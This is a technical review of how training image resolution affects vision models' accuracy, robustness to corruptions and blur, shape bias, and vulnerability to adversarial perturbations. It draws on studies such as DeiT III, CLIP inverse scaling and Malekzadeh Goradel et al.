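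The problem with this comparison is that the models trained at 224 probably never had the 20 epochs of fine-tuning at 224 that, according to the description of the experiment, every model in the table received. After 400 epochs, the scores of the 224 models for both ViT-B and ViT-L are identical on all three test sets (the third is the validation set with corrected labels) to those in another part of the paper, which compares ingredients of the ordinary recipe and mentions no fine-tuning. The scores for ViT-B and ViT-L after 800 epochs and ViT-H after 400 also match those in a comparison of training lengths. In addition, the text contrasts low-resolution training plus "a slight fine-tuning" with training from scratch at 224.

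The 20 epochs of fine-tuning might add a few tenths of a point at any resolution, enough to eliminate the advantage for ViT-B and most of it for ViT-L. This is only 2.5% to 5% more training, and another 400 epochs did not improve ViT-H at 224, but the paper's recipe for moving to a higher resolution uses a much lower learning rate than the main training (0.00001 against 0.003) and a stronger weight penalty. The paper lacks a control in which a 224 model is fine-tuned at 224 for 20 epochs with the same recipe.

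Object size accounts for some of the benefit too. The recipe tests on the full height of the photograph instead of a slightly smaller central crop, so the factor of 1.15 drops out of the earlier calculation. With the usual range of training crops, the average size ratio becomes

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} \approx 0.71 \cdot \frac{224}{K_{\text{train}}},$$

which equals 1 at a training resolution of about 159. Correcting the object size would therefore put the best resolution near 160 for every model, whether or not it overfits, and the best resolutions in the table run from 154 to 192. It is unclear how much of the match in object size survives the fine-tuning.

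Neither objection explains why the benefit for ViT-H grows with training time. On the validation set, the model trained at 154 led the one trained at 224 by 0.3 points after 400 epochs and 0.6 after 800. On ImageNet-V2, the lead grew from 0 to 1.0 points. Each change is calculated from four runs, so the expected noise is about 0.2 points on the validation set and 0.4 on ImageNet-V2. The growth on the validation set could easily be chance, but the growth on ImageNet-V2 probably isn't. Touvron and colleagues also say their training curves showed less overfitting in the larger models at low resolution, but the paper does not include the curves. Low resolution probably regularises a 632-million-parameter transformer over 800 epochs of ImageNet, but nobody has shown this for ViT-B.

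### Resizing and masking in CLIP training

If low resolution helps by preventing overfitting, it should stop helping when the model has plenty of data. Li, Wang and Xie (2023), in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, tested low resolution in that setting, though their aim was to save computation. They trained CLIP models on 400 million captioned images for only 6.4 passes through the data, compared with 400 or 800 in DeiT III, and then fine-tuned them briefly at 224×224.

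Li and colleagues reduced the number of image tokens by either resizing the image or masking (leaving out) some of its patches. They tested random masking, grid masking, which keeps one patch in each 2×2 group, and block masking, which removes large connected areas. Resizing keeps the whole scene but loses detail, while masking keeps the remaining patches sharp and the objects at full size but hides part of the scene. Both methods require the same computation at the same number of tokens, so computation can't explain differences between their results.

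The accuracies below are for ImageNet classification after fine-tuning, using only the class names. S/16, B/16 and L/16 have image encoders with 22, 87 and 304 million parameters. The token counts include the classification token.

| Image during main training | Tokens | S/16 | B/16 | L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 224×224 | 197 | 56.7 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| Resized to 112×112 | 50 | 54.7 | 62.9 | 68.9 |
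| Block masking | 50 | 53.4 | 61.4 | 68.5 |
| Random masking | 50 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 67.6 |
| Grid masking | 50 | 53.1 | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| Resized to 64×64 | 17 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
| Block masking | 17 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 62.9 |
| Random masking | 17 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 62.4 |

Resizing did not improve accuracy in any of these models. The only gain from using fewer image tokens in the main training was 0.3 points, for L/16 with half the image hidden by block masking. Larger models lost less accuracy from resizing, though. Training at 64×64 lowered accuracy by 6.2 points in the small model, 4.3 in the middle one and 3.0 in the large one. Li and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law, because larger models can be trained with fewer tokens. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, followed the same pattern.

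In both studies, low resolution looks better as the model grows, but it is a net benefit only in the study that repeats a small dataset hundreds of times. One would expect this pattern from a regulariser, but the evidence is weak because the studies also differ in the task, the loss and much else. A larger model may also lose less at low resolution simply because it can extract more from a small image, without any change in overfitting.

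With 50 tokens, resizing beat masking before the fine-tuning at 224 in the two smaller models, but not in the largest, L/16, which scored 65.1% after resizing and 65.9% after random masking. Fine-tuning then added 3.8 points to the resized model and 1.7 to the masked one. Resizing had shrunk the objects in the training images, so the model had more to gain from fine-tuning at the test size.

The practical benefit of training at low resolution is that it saves computation. L/16 trained at 64×64 is more accurate than B/16 trained at 224×224 (66.2% against 64.2%), so for a fixed amount of computation, a large model trained on small images is more accurate than a smaller model trained on large ones. This would be a good reason to train at low resolution even if it had no regularising effect.

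### Small images as extra data

Low-resolution images can also help when they add to the training set instead of replacing it. Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026), in *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, considered hospitals or wearable devices that can share only reduced versions of what they record. They write a full image as $x_h = x_l + x_r$, where $x_l$ is the low-resolution version, enlarged to the same size, and $x_r$ is the lost detail. The influence of an image is the amount by which adding it to the training set changes the probability distribution over trained models, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). If the loss is roughly linear in the image over the range of $x_r$, then approximately

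$$\left(1-\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}_h}{\mathrm{KL}_l} \le \left(1+\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|x_r\|_{\Sigma_g}^2}{\sigma_l^2}.$$

The denominator $\sigma_l^2$ is the variance of the loss on the low-resolution image across the models that training might produce. The numerator is the variance, across the same models, of the change in loss that the missing detail would cause. If the numerator is 1% of the denominator, the full image has between 0.81 and 1.21 times the influence of the small one. The difference in influence therefore depends on how sensitive the loss is to the missing detail, and even many missing pixels may make little difference.

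An image that influences a model can also make it less accurate. But in experiments with a vision transformer and a convolutional network, Frehr and colleagues found that extra low-resolution images improved accuracy on high-resolution ones when high-resolution training data were scarce. This benefit comes from having more data, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of downscaling an existing training set.

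### Noise, blur and weather

Accuracy on ordinary test photographs is a narrow measure of generalisation. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, adds noise, blur, fog, compression and other corruptions to the validation images at five strengths. Fog and changes of contrast mostly affect an image's low frequencies (its broad patterns), while pixel noise mostly affects its high frequencies (its fine detail).

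In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on 50,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained a two-stage model on 112×112 images for 150 epochs, then on 224×224 images for another 50. They measured accuracy with a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and compared the two-stage model with models trained at 224×224 throughout.

| Test images | 224 throughout, 200 epochs | 224 throughout, 250 epochs | 112 then 224, 200 epochs |
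|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| All corruptions, average | 39.3 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| Contrast | 45.8 | 51.5 | 55.2 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| Frost | 36.6 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 37.2 | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| Defocus blur | 33.8 | 42.0 | 40.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 21.7 | 32.1 | 29.6 |

The measured benefit of low-resolution training depends on the baseline. When both models train for 200 epochs, low-resolution training appears to add 7.3 points under corruption. Compared with the 224 model trained for 250 epochs, which is about as accurate on clean images, it scores 0.2 points lower under corruption. The 224 model gained five points on clean images between 200 and 250 epochs, so it was still learning at 200, not overfitting. Low-resolution training sped up learning here, with no sign of regularisation.

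The two-stage model does better than the 250-epoch model under contrast changes, fog and frost, but worse under noise and the two kinds of blur in the table. This is the reverse of what one might expect from a model that spent three quarters of its training on coarse images. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last stage matters most because the model sees fine detail late and comes to rely on it. To counter this, they replaced random patches with noise during the second stage, which raised the two-stage model's accuracy under the four kinds of pixel noise by 22 to 29 points. These noisy patches account for most of the finished method's robustness. In its full-scale test on ImageNet, the method cut training from 16.6 to 10.3 days. Clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%, and error on ImageNet-C was nearly the same.

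The resolution of the first stage can also be too low. Starting at 96×96 gave 77.2% accuracy on clean images, while starting at 64×64 gave only 70.6%. Fifty epochs at full resolution did not make up for the detail missing from the first 150.

### Blur early or blur throughout

Blurring removes detail without changing object size, so it separates the effect of losing detail from the other effects of resizing. In several experiments, a model stayed robust to blur only if its training continued to include blurred images until the end.

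Raj and Gandhi (2025) based the training schedule in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* on infants' vision, which starts out blurry and sharpens over time. On the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, the schedule has 13 epochs of strong blur (a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 pixels), 27 of weaker blur and 160 with mostly the original images. The later stages also replay earlier blur levels, so about 20% of the images in the last stage are still blurred.

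With the blur schedule, a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, made errors on 18.8% of corrupted images instead of 25.0%, but its error on clean images rose from 5.2% to 6.9%. The trade-off was worse on 224×224 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where, in a single run, ResNet-50's error fell by 2.8 points on corrupted images but rose by 5.0 points on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the schedule helped against most corruptions but made the network less accurate when brightness or contrast changed.

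The gradual schedule contributes little. When Raj and Gandhi blurred a constant 20% of the images throughout training, the corruption error was 18.0%, compared with 17.6% with the schedule and 24.6% with ordinary training. The constant mix also did slightly better on clean images. Without replay, a network that started with 20 blurred epochs ended with a corruption error of 23.5% and a clean error of 20.2%. That clean error is strangely high for a network that spent its last 180 epochs on sharp images. Raj and Gandhi attribute it to forgetting, but forgetting how to handle blurred images should not make a network four times worse on sharp ones.

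FixRes, which is closer to actual low-resolution training than the blur schedule is, left the clean error on CIFAR-10 unchanged but raised the corruption error from 24.6% to 27.2%. A PGD attack with a budget of 2/255 succeeded against it 59.2% of the time, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training and 50.4% for the blur schedule. These results may not carry over to larger photographs, because CIFAR-10 images contain so little detail.

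Earlier studies also found that the benefits of training on blurred images largely disappear if training ends with only sharp ones. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with eight random starts per condition. Networks trained on an even mix of sharp and blurred images recognized blurred objects about as well as people did. Those that moved from blurred to sharp images, with only sharp ones in the last 20 of 60 epochs, were barely better than networks that had never seen blur. Avberšek and colleagues, in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, likewise found that the benefits lasted only while blurred images stayed in the training set. These results suggest that a model trained at low resolution and then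 fine-tuned at full resolution, as in DeiT III, would not keep much robustness to blur.

### Shape, texture and unfamiliar images

A common explanation for any robustness gained this way is that blur hides texture and forces the model to use shape. Researchers test this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the fraction of decisions that follow the shape, out of those that follow either the shape or the texture, and it is about 0.96 for people.

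Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested blur separately from two other limits of infant vision, weak colour and poor contrast sensitivity. They simulated poor contrast sensitivity by deleting the weakest frequency components of each image, whether coarse or fine. Blur alone raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 only from 0.34 to 0.41. The contrast treatment alone raised it to 0.73, and all three together raised it to 0.85. Blur helped against some blur corruptions and JPEG compression, but hardly against noise or weather, while the contrast treatment helped against most corruptions and against adversarial attacks. They trained each of the seven combinations only once, but the difference between 0.41 and 0.73 is large.

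Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found larger effects from blur. They trained eight convolutional architectures on ImageNet with five equally frequent blur levels, from none to a standard deviation of 8 pixels. Shape bias rose substantially, and the networks became more robust to most ImageNet-C corruptions, including noise. The amount of blur probably explains much of the difference in results. Four fifths of their images were blurred, some heavily, and the blur never faded out as it did for Lu and colleagues. With much milder blur, Jang and Tong also saw only a small shift towards shape.

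The CLIP study has the most relevant results on low-resolution training and unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a large model mostly at 84×84, and it scored 77.9% on ImageNet. OpenCLIP-H/14, a public model of the same size trained at 224×224 on the same collection of images, scored 78.0%. The low-resolution model did better on photographs selected because they fool classifiers (66.2% against 59.2%), on artistic renditions (91.3% against 89.3%) and on sketches (68.4% against 66.6%). These results show that a model can train almost entirely on tiny images without becoming fragile, but not that the tiny images made it more robust, because the two models also differ in their captions, their colour augmentation and the number of images they saw.

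The argument so far assumes that coarse structure is the more reliable guide to what an image contains, which is not true for some tasks. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines classification tasks that depend on texture and finds that networks trained on ordinary images rely on low frequencies as a shortcut. Fog heavily alters those frequencies, which lowers accuracy. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%, but made the networks more vulnerable to corruptions that damage fine detail. Low-resolution training keeps the coarse structure and discards the texture, so it would probably make networks rely more on the shortcut in tasks like these.

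## Input dimension and vulnerability to attack

A larger image gives an attacker more pixel values to change. If the attacker may change each one by a fixed amount, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the model's output. Experiments on ordinarily trained networks mostly find that larger inputs are easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that vulnerability grows as the square root of the input dimension $d$, and so in proportion to the image's side length, because of how the networks' weights are set. A competing explanation attributes the vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional space, but it relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for photographs. The trend depends on how the perturbation is measured. In the largest set of experiments, higher resolution made the models easier to attack when the perturbation was measured per pixel, but harder to attack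 when it was measured by total length.

### The square-root law

The argument starts with the gradient. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly $\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$, so an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can raise it by about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} \nabla_x L\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that defines the budget. For a per-pixel (L-infinity) budget, the dual is the L1 norm, because a gradient-sign step adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With random noise, most of the entries' contributions would cancel out. For an L2 budget, the dual is also the L2 norm.

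The next premise is that a fair comparison allows the same change per pixel at every size. As described earlier, this means setting $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$. If the gradient's entries have typical size $g$, its $q$-norm is about $d^{1/q}g$, and the increase in loss is

$$\epsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}\cdot d^{1/q}\,g = \epsilon_\infty\, d\, g.$$

The choice of norm drops out. Vulnerability stays constant only if $g$ shrinks as fast as $1/d$.

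The last premise is that, before training, software draws each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the neuron's number of inputs, which keeps signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes this scaling as standard in theory and practice. A neuron that takes the whole image as input therefore has weights of variance $1/d$ and typical size $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient's entries shrink as $1/\sqrt d$ instead of $1/d$, and vulnerability grows as $d/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to $d$ because they did not account for weights shrinking as the number of inputs grows.

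A single linear neuron shows the size of the effect. Its output is $o=\sum_i w_i x_i$, with Gaussian weights of variance $1/d$, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. An attacker who changes every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by

$$\Delta o = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| \approx \epsilon\, d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}.$$

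With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the attack shifts the output by about 1.4 at 32×32 and 9.7 at 224×224. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the output's standard deviation stays at most 1 at both sizes. Random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255 shifts the output by only about 0.03 at either size.

This result depends on the per-pixel budget. At 32×32, a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of 1.74. An attacker limited to that L2 length can move the neuron by about 1.74 at either size, because the weight vector has a length of about 1 regardless of $d$.

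### From one neuron to a network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks by counting paths. A network with two hidden layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons has $n_1 n_2$ paths from a pixel to an output, and each active path adds the product of its weights to the gradient. The ReLU activation function sets negative values to zero, which switches off about half the neurons, and the usual initialization compensates by doubling the variance of the weights. On average, each path then contributes $1/(d\,n_1 n_2)$ to the squared gradient, and all the paths together contribute $1/d$. The widths of the hidden layers cancel, so the square-root law holds for both fully connected and convolutional networks.

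The proof does not cover residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output), so it does not apply to ResNet-50. Average pooling is another exception, because a layer that averages $a$ values uses fixed weights of $1/a$, smaller than the usual $1/\sqrt a$. In theory, a convolutional network that shrinks its feature maps only by averaging would be equally robust at every resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and found them more robust than networks that shrink their maps by skipping positions or keeping the maximum, but less robust than the theory implied. The averaging networks' gradients were about ten times as large after training as at initialization.

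Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that, with high probability, the output of a random network of fixed depth changes sign under a perturbation whose L2 length is of order $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the image's own length. The length of an image grows as $\sqrt d$, so the perturbation needs about the same total length at every image size and gets smaller per pixel. These networks behave like the single neuron in this respect because they are nearly linear close to any given image. The result fails for extremely deep random networks, whose output hardly depends on the input.

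### What training changes

All of this describes networks with random weights. To test whether the law also holds for trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size. The networks had the same number of parameters, and their filters covered the same part of the picture at every size. The PGD attack could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

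After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with it. Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes.

Adversarial training weakened the effect. For small budgets, training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images is approximately the same as adding a penalty on the gradient:

$$L(x,y) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q.$$

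As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks against stronger attacks, vulnerability depended less on image size, until the dependence disappeared. Accuracy barely changed at first and began to fall only when the dependence was nearly gone. At a given accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes.

The single-neuron example helps explain why this is possible. Enlarging an image from 32×32 to 224×224 by copying turns each pixel into a block of 49 identical ones. On clean images, the 49 weights in a block affect the output only through their sum, so the neuron can fit those images with unequal weights, and an attacker can exploit the differences. If the weights were equal, the neuron would average each block, and the attack would move its output by 1.4 again instead of 9.7.

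*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves that enlarging images this way never makes robust classification harder in principle. A classifier for images enlarged $b$ times can average each $b\times b$ block and pass the result to a classifier for the originals. Averaging reduces a perturbation of L2 length $b\epsilon$ to at most $\epsilon$, so the enlarged images can be just as safe at the same change per pixel. In the paper's experiments with enlarged MNIST digits, classifiers with ordinary training were far less robust than this, and larger digits were much easier to attack. After adversarial training, the L2 length needed to fool the classifier doubled each time the side length doubled, as the proof allows, so the extra vulnerability on enlarged images comes from training and not from the images.

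Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank 256×256 photographs from 12 merged ImageNet classes to several sizes, and vulnerability again grew with image size. But adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the original photographs than on the shrunken ones. Shrinking removed useful detail, so it was a worse defence than adversarial training at full size.

The growth with $\sqrt d$ was also a form of overfitting. On the training images, gradients shrank during training and ended up the same size at every resolution, even without adversarial training, but on test images they grew and scaled as $\sqrt d$. The last part of training improved accuracy a little but made the networks much more vulnerable, so stopping early was a partial defence. A regulariser might therefore reduce vulnerability as well as error. Low-resolution training may not reduce vulnerability,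 however, since FixRes made a CIFAR-10 network slightly easier to attack in Raj and Gandhi's experiments.

### Concentration of measure

The rival explanation is based on the space of images rather than the network. An image with $d$ values between 0 and 1 is a point in a $d$-dimensional cube. Nearly all the volume of such a cube tends to lie close to any region that fills at least half of it, a property called concentration of measure.

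For example, a classifier might divide the cube according to whether an image's average brightness is above 0.5. For an image of pure noise, the distance to the dividing plane has a standard deviation of 0.29, regardless of the number of dimensions. The cube's diagonal is $\sqrt d$, which is 55 at 32×32 and 388 at 224×224, so crossing the plane typically takes a change of about 1.3/255 per value at the smaller size and 0.2/255 at the larger.

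*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* turns this into a bound for every possible classifier. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class $c$, and let $U_c$ be the highest probability density of the class's images, which is 1 if they are spread evenly over the cube. A random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

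$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

(The exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found a misprint in the published theorem.) For $U_c=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the bound is above 99%. At 224×224, a perturbation of length 1 changes each value by about 0.7/255.

Photographs are not spread evenly over the cube, though. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so almost every point in the cube looks like static, and the images of any one class occupy a tiny part of it. If they fit into a region of volume $V$, their density must be at least $1/V$ somewhere. Let $V=e^{-\lambda d}$, and let $\gamma=\epsilon^2/d$ be the mean squared change per value. The bound is then no higher than

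$$1 - \frac{e^{-d(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is larger than $\pi\gamma$, the exponent is positive and grows with $d$, and the expression is far below zero for any realistic image size. Every probability is at least zero, so the bound gives no information.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by fitting a box around all the images of a class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary most. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is $e^{-\lambda}$. For photographs of seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96, so the mean side length fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The lowest $\lambda$ for any class was 0.66, for pizza at 32×32. For the bound to be useful at that $\lambda$, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.21 or more, which means changing a typical value by nearly half the brightness range. None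 of their untargeted attacks needed a $\gamma$ above 0.0007 to fool a model on 90% of images.

The estimates at 96×96 are less reliable. Fitting the box requires more images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used flips, crops and other alterations to produce at least 30,000 images per class, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions. With so few images, the fitted box is probably too thin in some directions. At 32×32, with about ten images per dimension, the bound still fails by a factor of several hundred.

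Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small volume. This concentration does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region, but a robust classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a similar objection to concentration arguments, which is that the closeness of most points to a boundary doesn't matter if natural images are among the few points that aren't close to one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real image classes are far enough apart. Pal and colleagues point to human vision as evidence that fairly robust classification of photographs is possible.

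The tiny volume that images occupy in input space can contribute to vulnerability, because training does little to constrain how a network responds in directions along which the training images never vary. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the gap between the number of input values and the number of directions in which images actually vary. MNIST digits have 784 values but vary locally in only about 13 to 38 directions, depending on the estimation method. They proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence, a larger gap reduces the perturbation needed to fool the network without reducing accuracy on ordinary data. They give images with needlessly high resolution as an example of such a gap.

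Haldar and colleagues' proof assumes that each cluster of images has its own small random offset in the unused directions, which the network learns to rely on. Copying pixels creates no such offset. They find that without it, the weights in the unused directions disappear if training runs to convergence, but in practice training stops earlier and some of the random initial weights remain. These remaining weights could explain why the square-root law, derived for untrained networks, still held for trained ones on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

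### Photographs at four resolutions

The most extensive experiments on real photographs are those of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

They shrank every image in three datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures: ResNet-50, the small MobileNetV3, EfficientNetV2, and a frozen CLIP encoder with a small trainable classifier on top. Each architecture had four versions, one each with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and AI denoising of the input. This made 192 networks.

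The attack took small gradient steps until the model made a mistake, which gave an estimate of the smallest perturbation needed to fool it on each image. The main result is the distortion needed to fool a model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured distortion as the mean squared change per value, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table shows this distortion for the most robust model at each size. It also shows the distortion converted to the typical change per value (its square root) and to the L2 length of the whole perturbation.

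| Dataset and measure | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, mean squared change (millionths) | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VegSeed, typical change (in 255ths) | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed, L2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, mean squared change (millionths) | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| Food-30, typical change (in 255ths) | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
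| Food-30, L2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, mean squared change (millionths) | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| ResynthDB, typical change (in 255ths) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ResynthDB, L2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The mean squared distortion fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB as input size increased from 64×64 to 400×400. On Food-30, the distortion fell with every increase in size for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence.

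These factors do not describe any single network, because the most robust model is not always the same one. On ResynthDB, the distortion fell 8-fold for the ordinary EfficientNet but 132-fold for the ordinary ResNet-50. Generators probably leave faint traces in the fine detail of their images, which would make a model at high resolution both accurate and easy to fool. At 400×400, the ordinary ResNet-50 needed a typical change of only 0.06/255. Saving the image in an 8-bit format would probably erase most of this change, so an attacker might not be able to use it in practice.

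### Total length or change per pixel

The L2 rows of the table show the opposite trend. The total length of the perturbation needed to fool the best model was greater at 400×400 than at 64×64 on all three datasets, rising from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30. An experimenter who gave every model the same L2 budget would conclude that these high-resolution models were more robust.

The square-root law falls between the two trends. Under the law, the L2 length stays constant, so the typical change per value falls in inverse proportion to the side length, by a factor of 6.25 from 64 to 400. For the best models, the actual factors were 3.9 on VegSeed, 2.4 on Food-30 and 4.7 on ResynthDB, so they lost robustness more slowly than the law implies. The ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB lost it faster, by a factor of 11.5.

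The change per value is the better measure of whether a person would notice the perturbation. The L2 length of a natural image grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of fixed length becomes fainter relative to a larger image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend the per-pixel budget because it keeps the ratio of image to perturbation constant. This budget may even understate the vulnerability of large images, because their noise is finer and harder to see on a screen of fixed size. It helps to check which budget each study holds fixed before comparing results.

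### Accuracy, pretraining and the defences

The low-resolution models were generally less accurate on clean images, which complicates the comparison. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked only images that a model had classified correctly. A weaker model gets mostly the easy images right, and these may also be harder to attack, so this selection could make low-resolution models look more robust than they are. If errors on clean images also count as failures, the high-resolution models can do better against very small perturbations because they make fewer of these errors, but they do worse against larger perturbations. Differences in accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because vulnerability also grew with size on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where accuracy was the same at every size.

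Pretraining is another possible confounder. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them at each size. Such networks usually train on images of about 224 pixels or somewhat larger, so 64×64 was a much bigger departure from their original training than 256×256. If this mismatch made networks easier to fool, the 64×64 models should have been especially vulnerable, but they were the hardest to fool. Fine-tuning could still have changed the networks more at 64×64 and made them more robust. Training every network from scratch at its own size would settle this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did so for small networks and found the same trend.

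The adversarial training may also have favoured models with small inputs. The attack on each training image took up to 200 steps of size 0.01. If 0.01 was the L2 length of a step, as is usual for such attacks, no training perturbation was longer than 2. That amounts to 4.6/255 per value at 64×64 but only 0.7/255 at 400×400, so the models with larger inputs would have trained against much weaker attacks. This could exaggerate the trend among the defended models, which make up most of the table, but the undefended models showed the trend too.

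### Forcing a particular mistake

The attacks described so far succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, for example by trying to make the model classify a pizza as a macaron. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated their attacks on the most robust models, using each class in turn as the target.

| Targeted distortion as a multiple of untargeted | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
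|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average target | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Food-30, average target | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| ResynthDB, average target | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

These are ratios of squared changes. The typical change per value was 1.5 to 2 times as large for an attack aimed at an average target as for one that accepted any mistake. This ratio fell as input size increased on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell and then rose, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute to numerical noise in the very small perturbations at 400×400.

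They also proved that the relative size of the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen class should vanish as $d$ grows. If every class region fills at least a fraction $V_0$ of the cube, reaching a chosen region takes an extra L2 length of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$. For $V_0=1/15$, this is 0.93 at any resolution, so the extra change per pixel becomes negligible as the number of pixels grows. But the proof relies on concentration of measure and needs a bound on the class densities, so it fails for photographs, like the untargeted bound, and the measurements are better evidence.

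### The attacker's pixels and the model's pixels

Two experiments help to separate the number of values the attacker can change from the resolution at which the model works.

In the CLIP classifier of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the encoder resizes every image to 224×224, so neither its input resolution nor the apparent object size changes. But the attacker alters the image before it is resized. On Food-30, the distortion needed to fool the ordinarily trained version still fell about 6.5-fold as image size increased from 64×64 to 400×400, and on ResynthDB it fell 26-fold. A classifier can therefore become more vulnerable as image size increases, even if its encoder's input resolution stays fixed.

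Detail still varies in this comparison, because a 64×64 image is blurry when enlarged to 224×224. The step from 256×256 to 400×400 is a cleaner comparison, since the encoder shrinks both to 224×224 and receives about the same detail. The distortion still fell 1.8-fold on Food-30 and 2.6-fold on ResynthDB. Part of this drop may come from the resizing. Bilinear interpolation gives some of the original pixels more weight than others when it shrinks an image, and an attacker can concentrate the changes on those pixels. The small classifier on top was also trained separately at each size.

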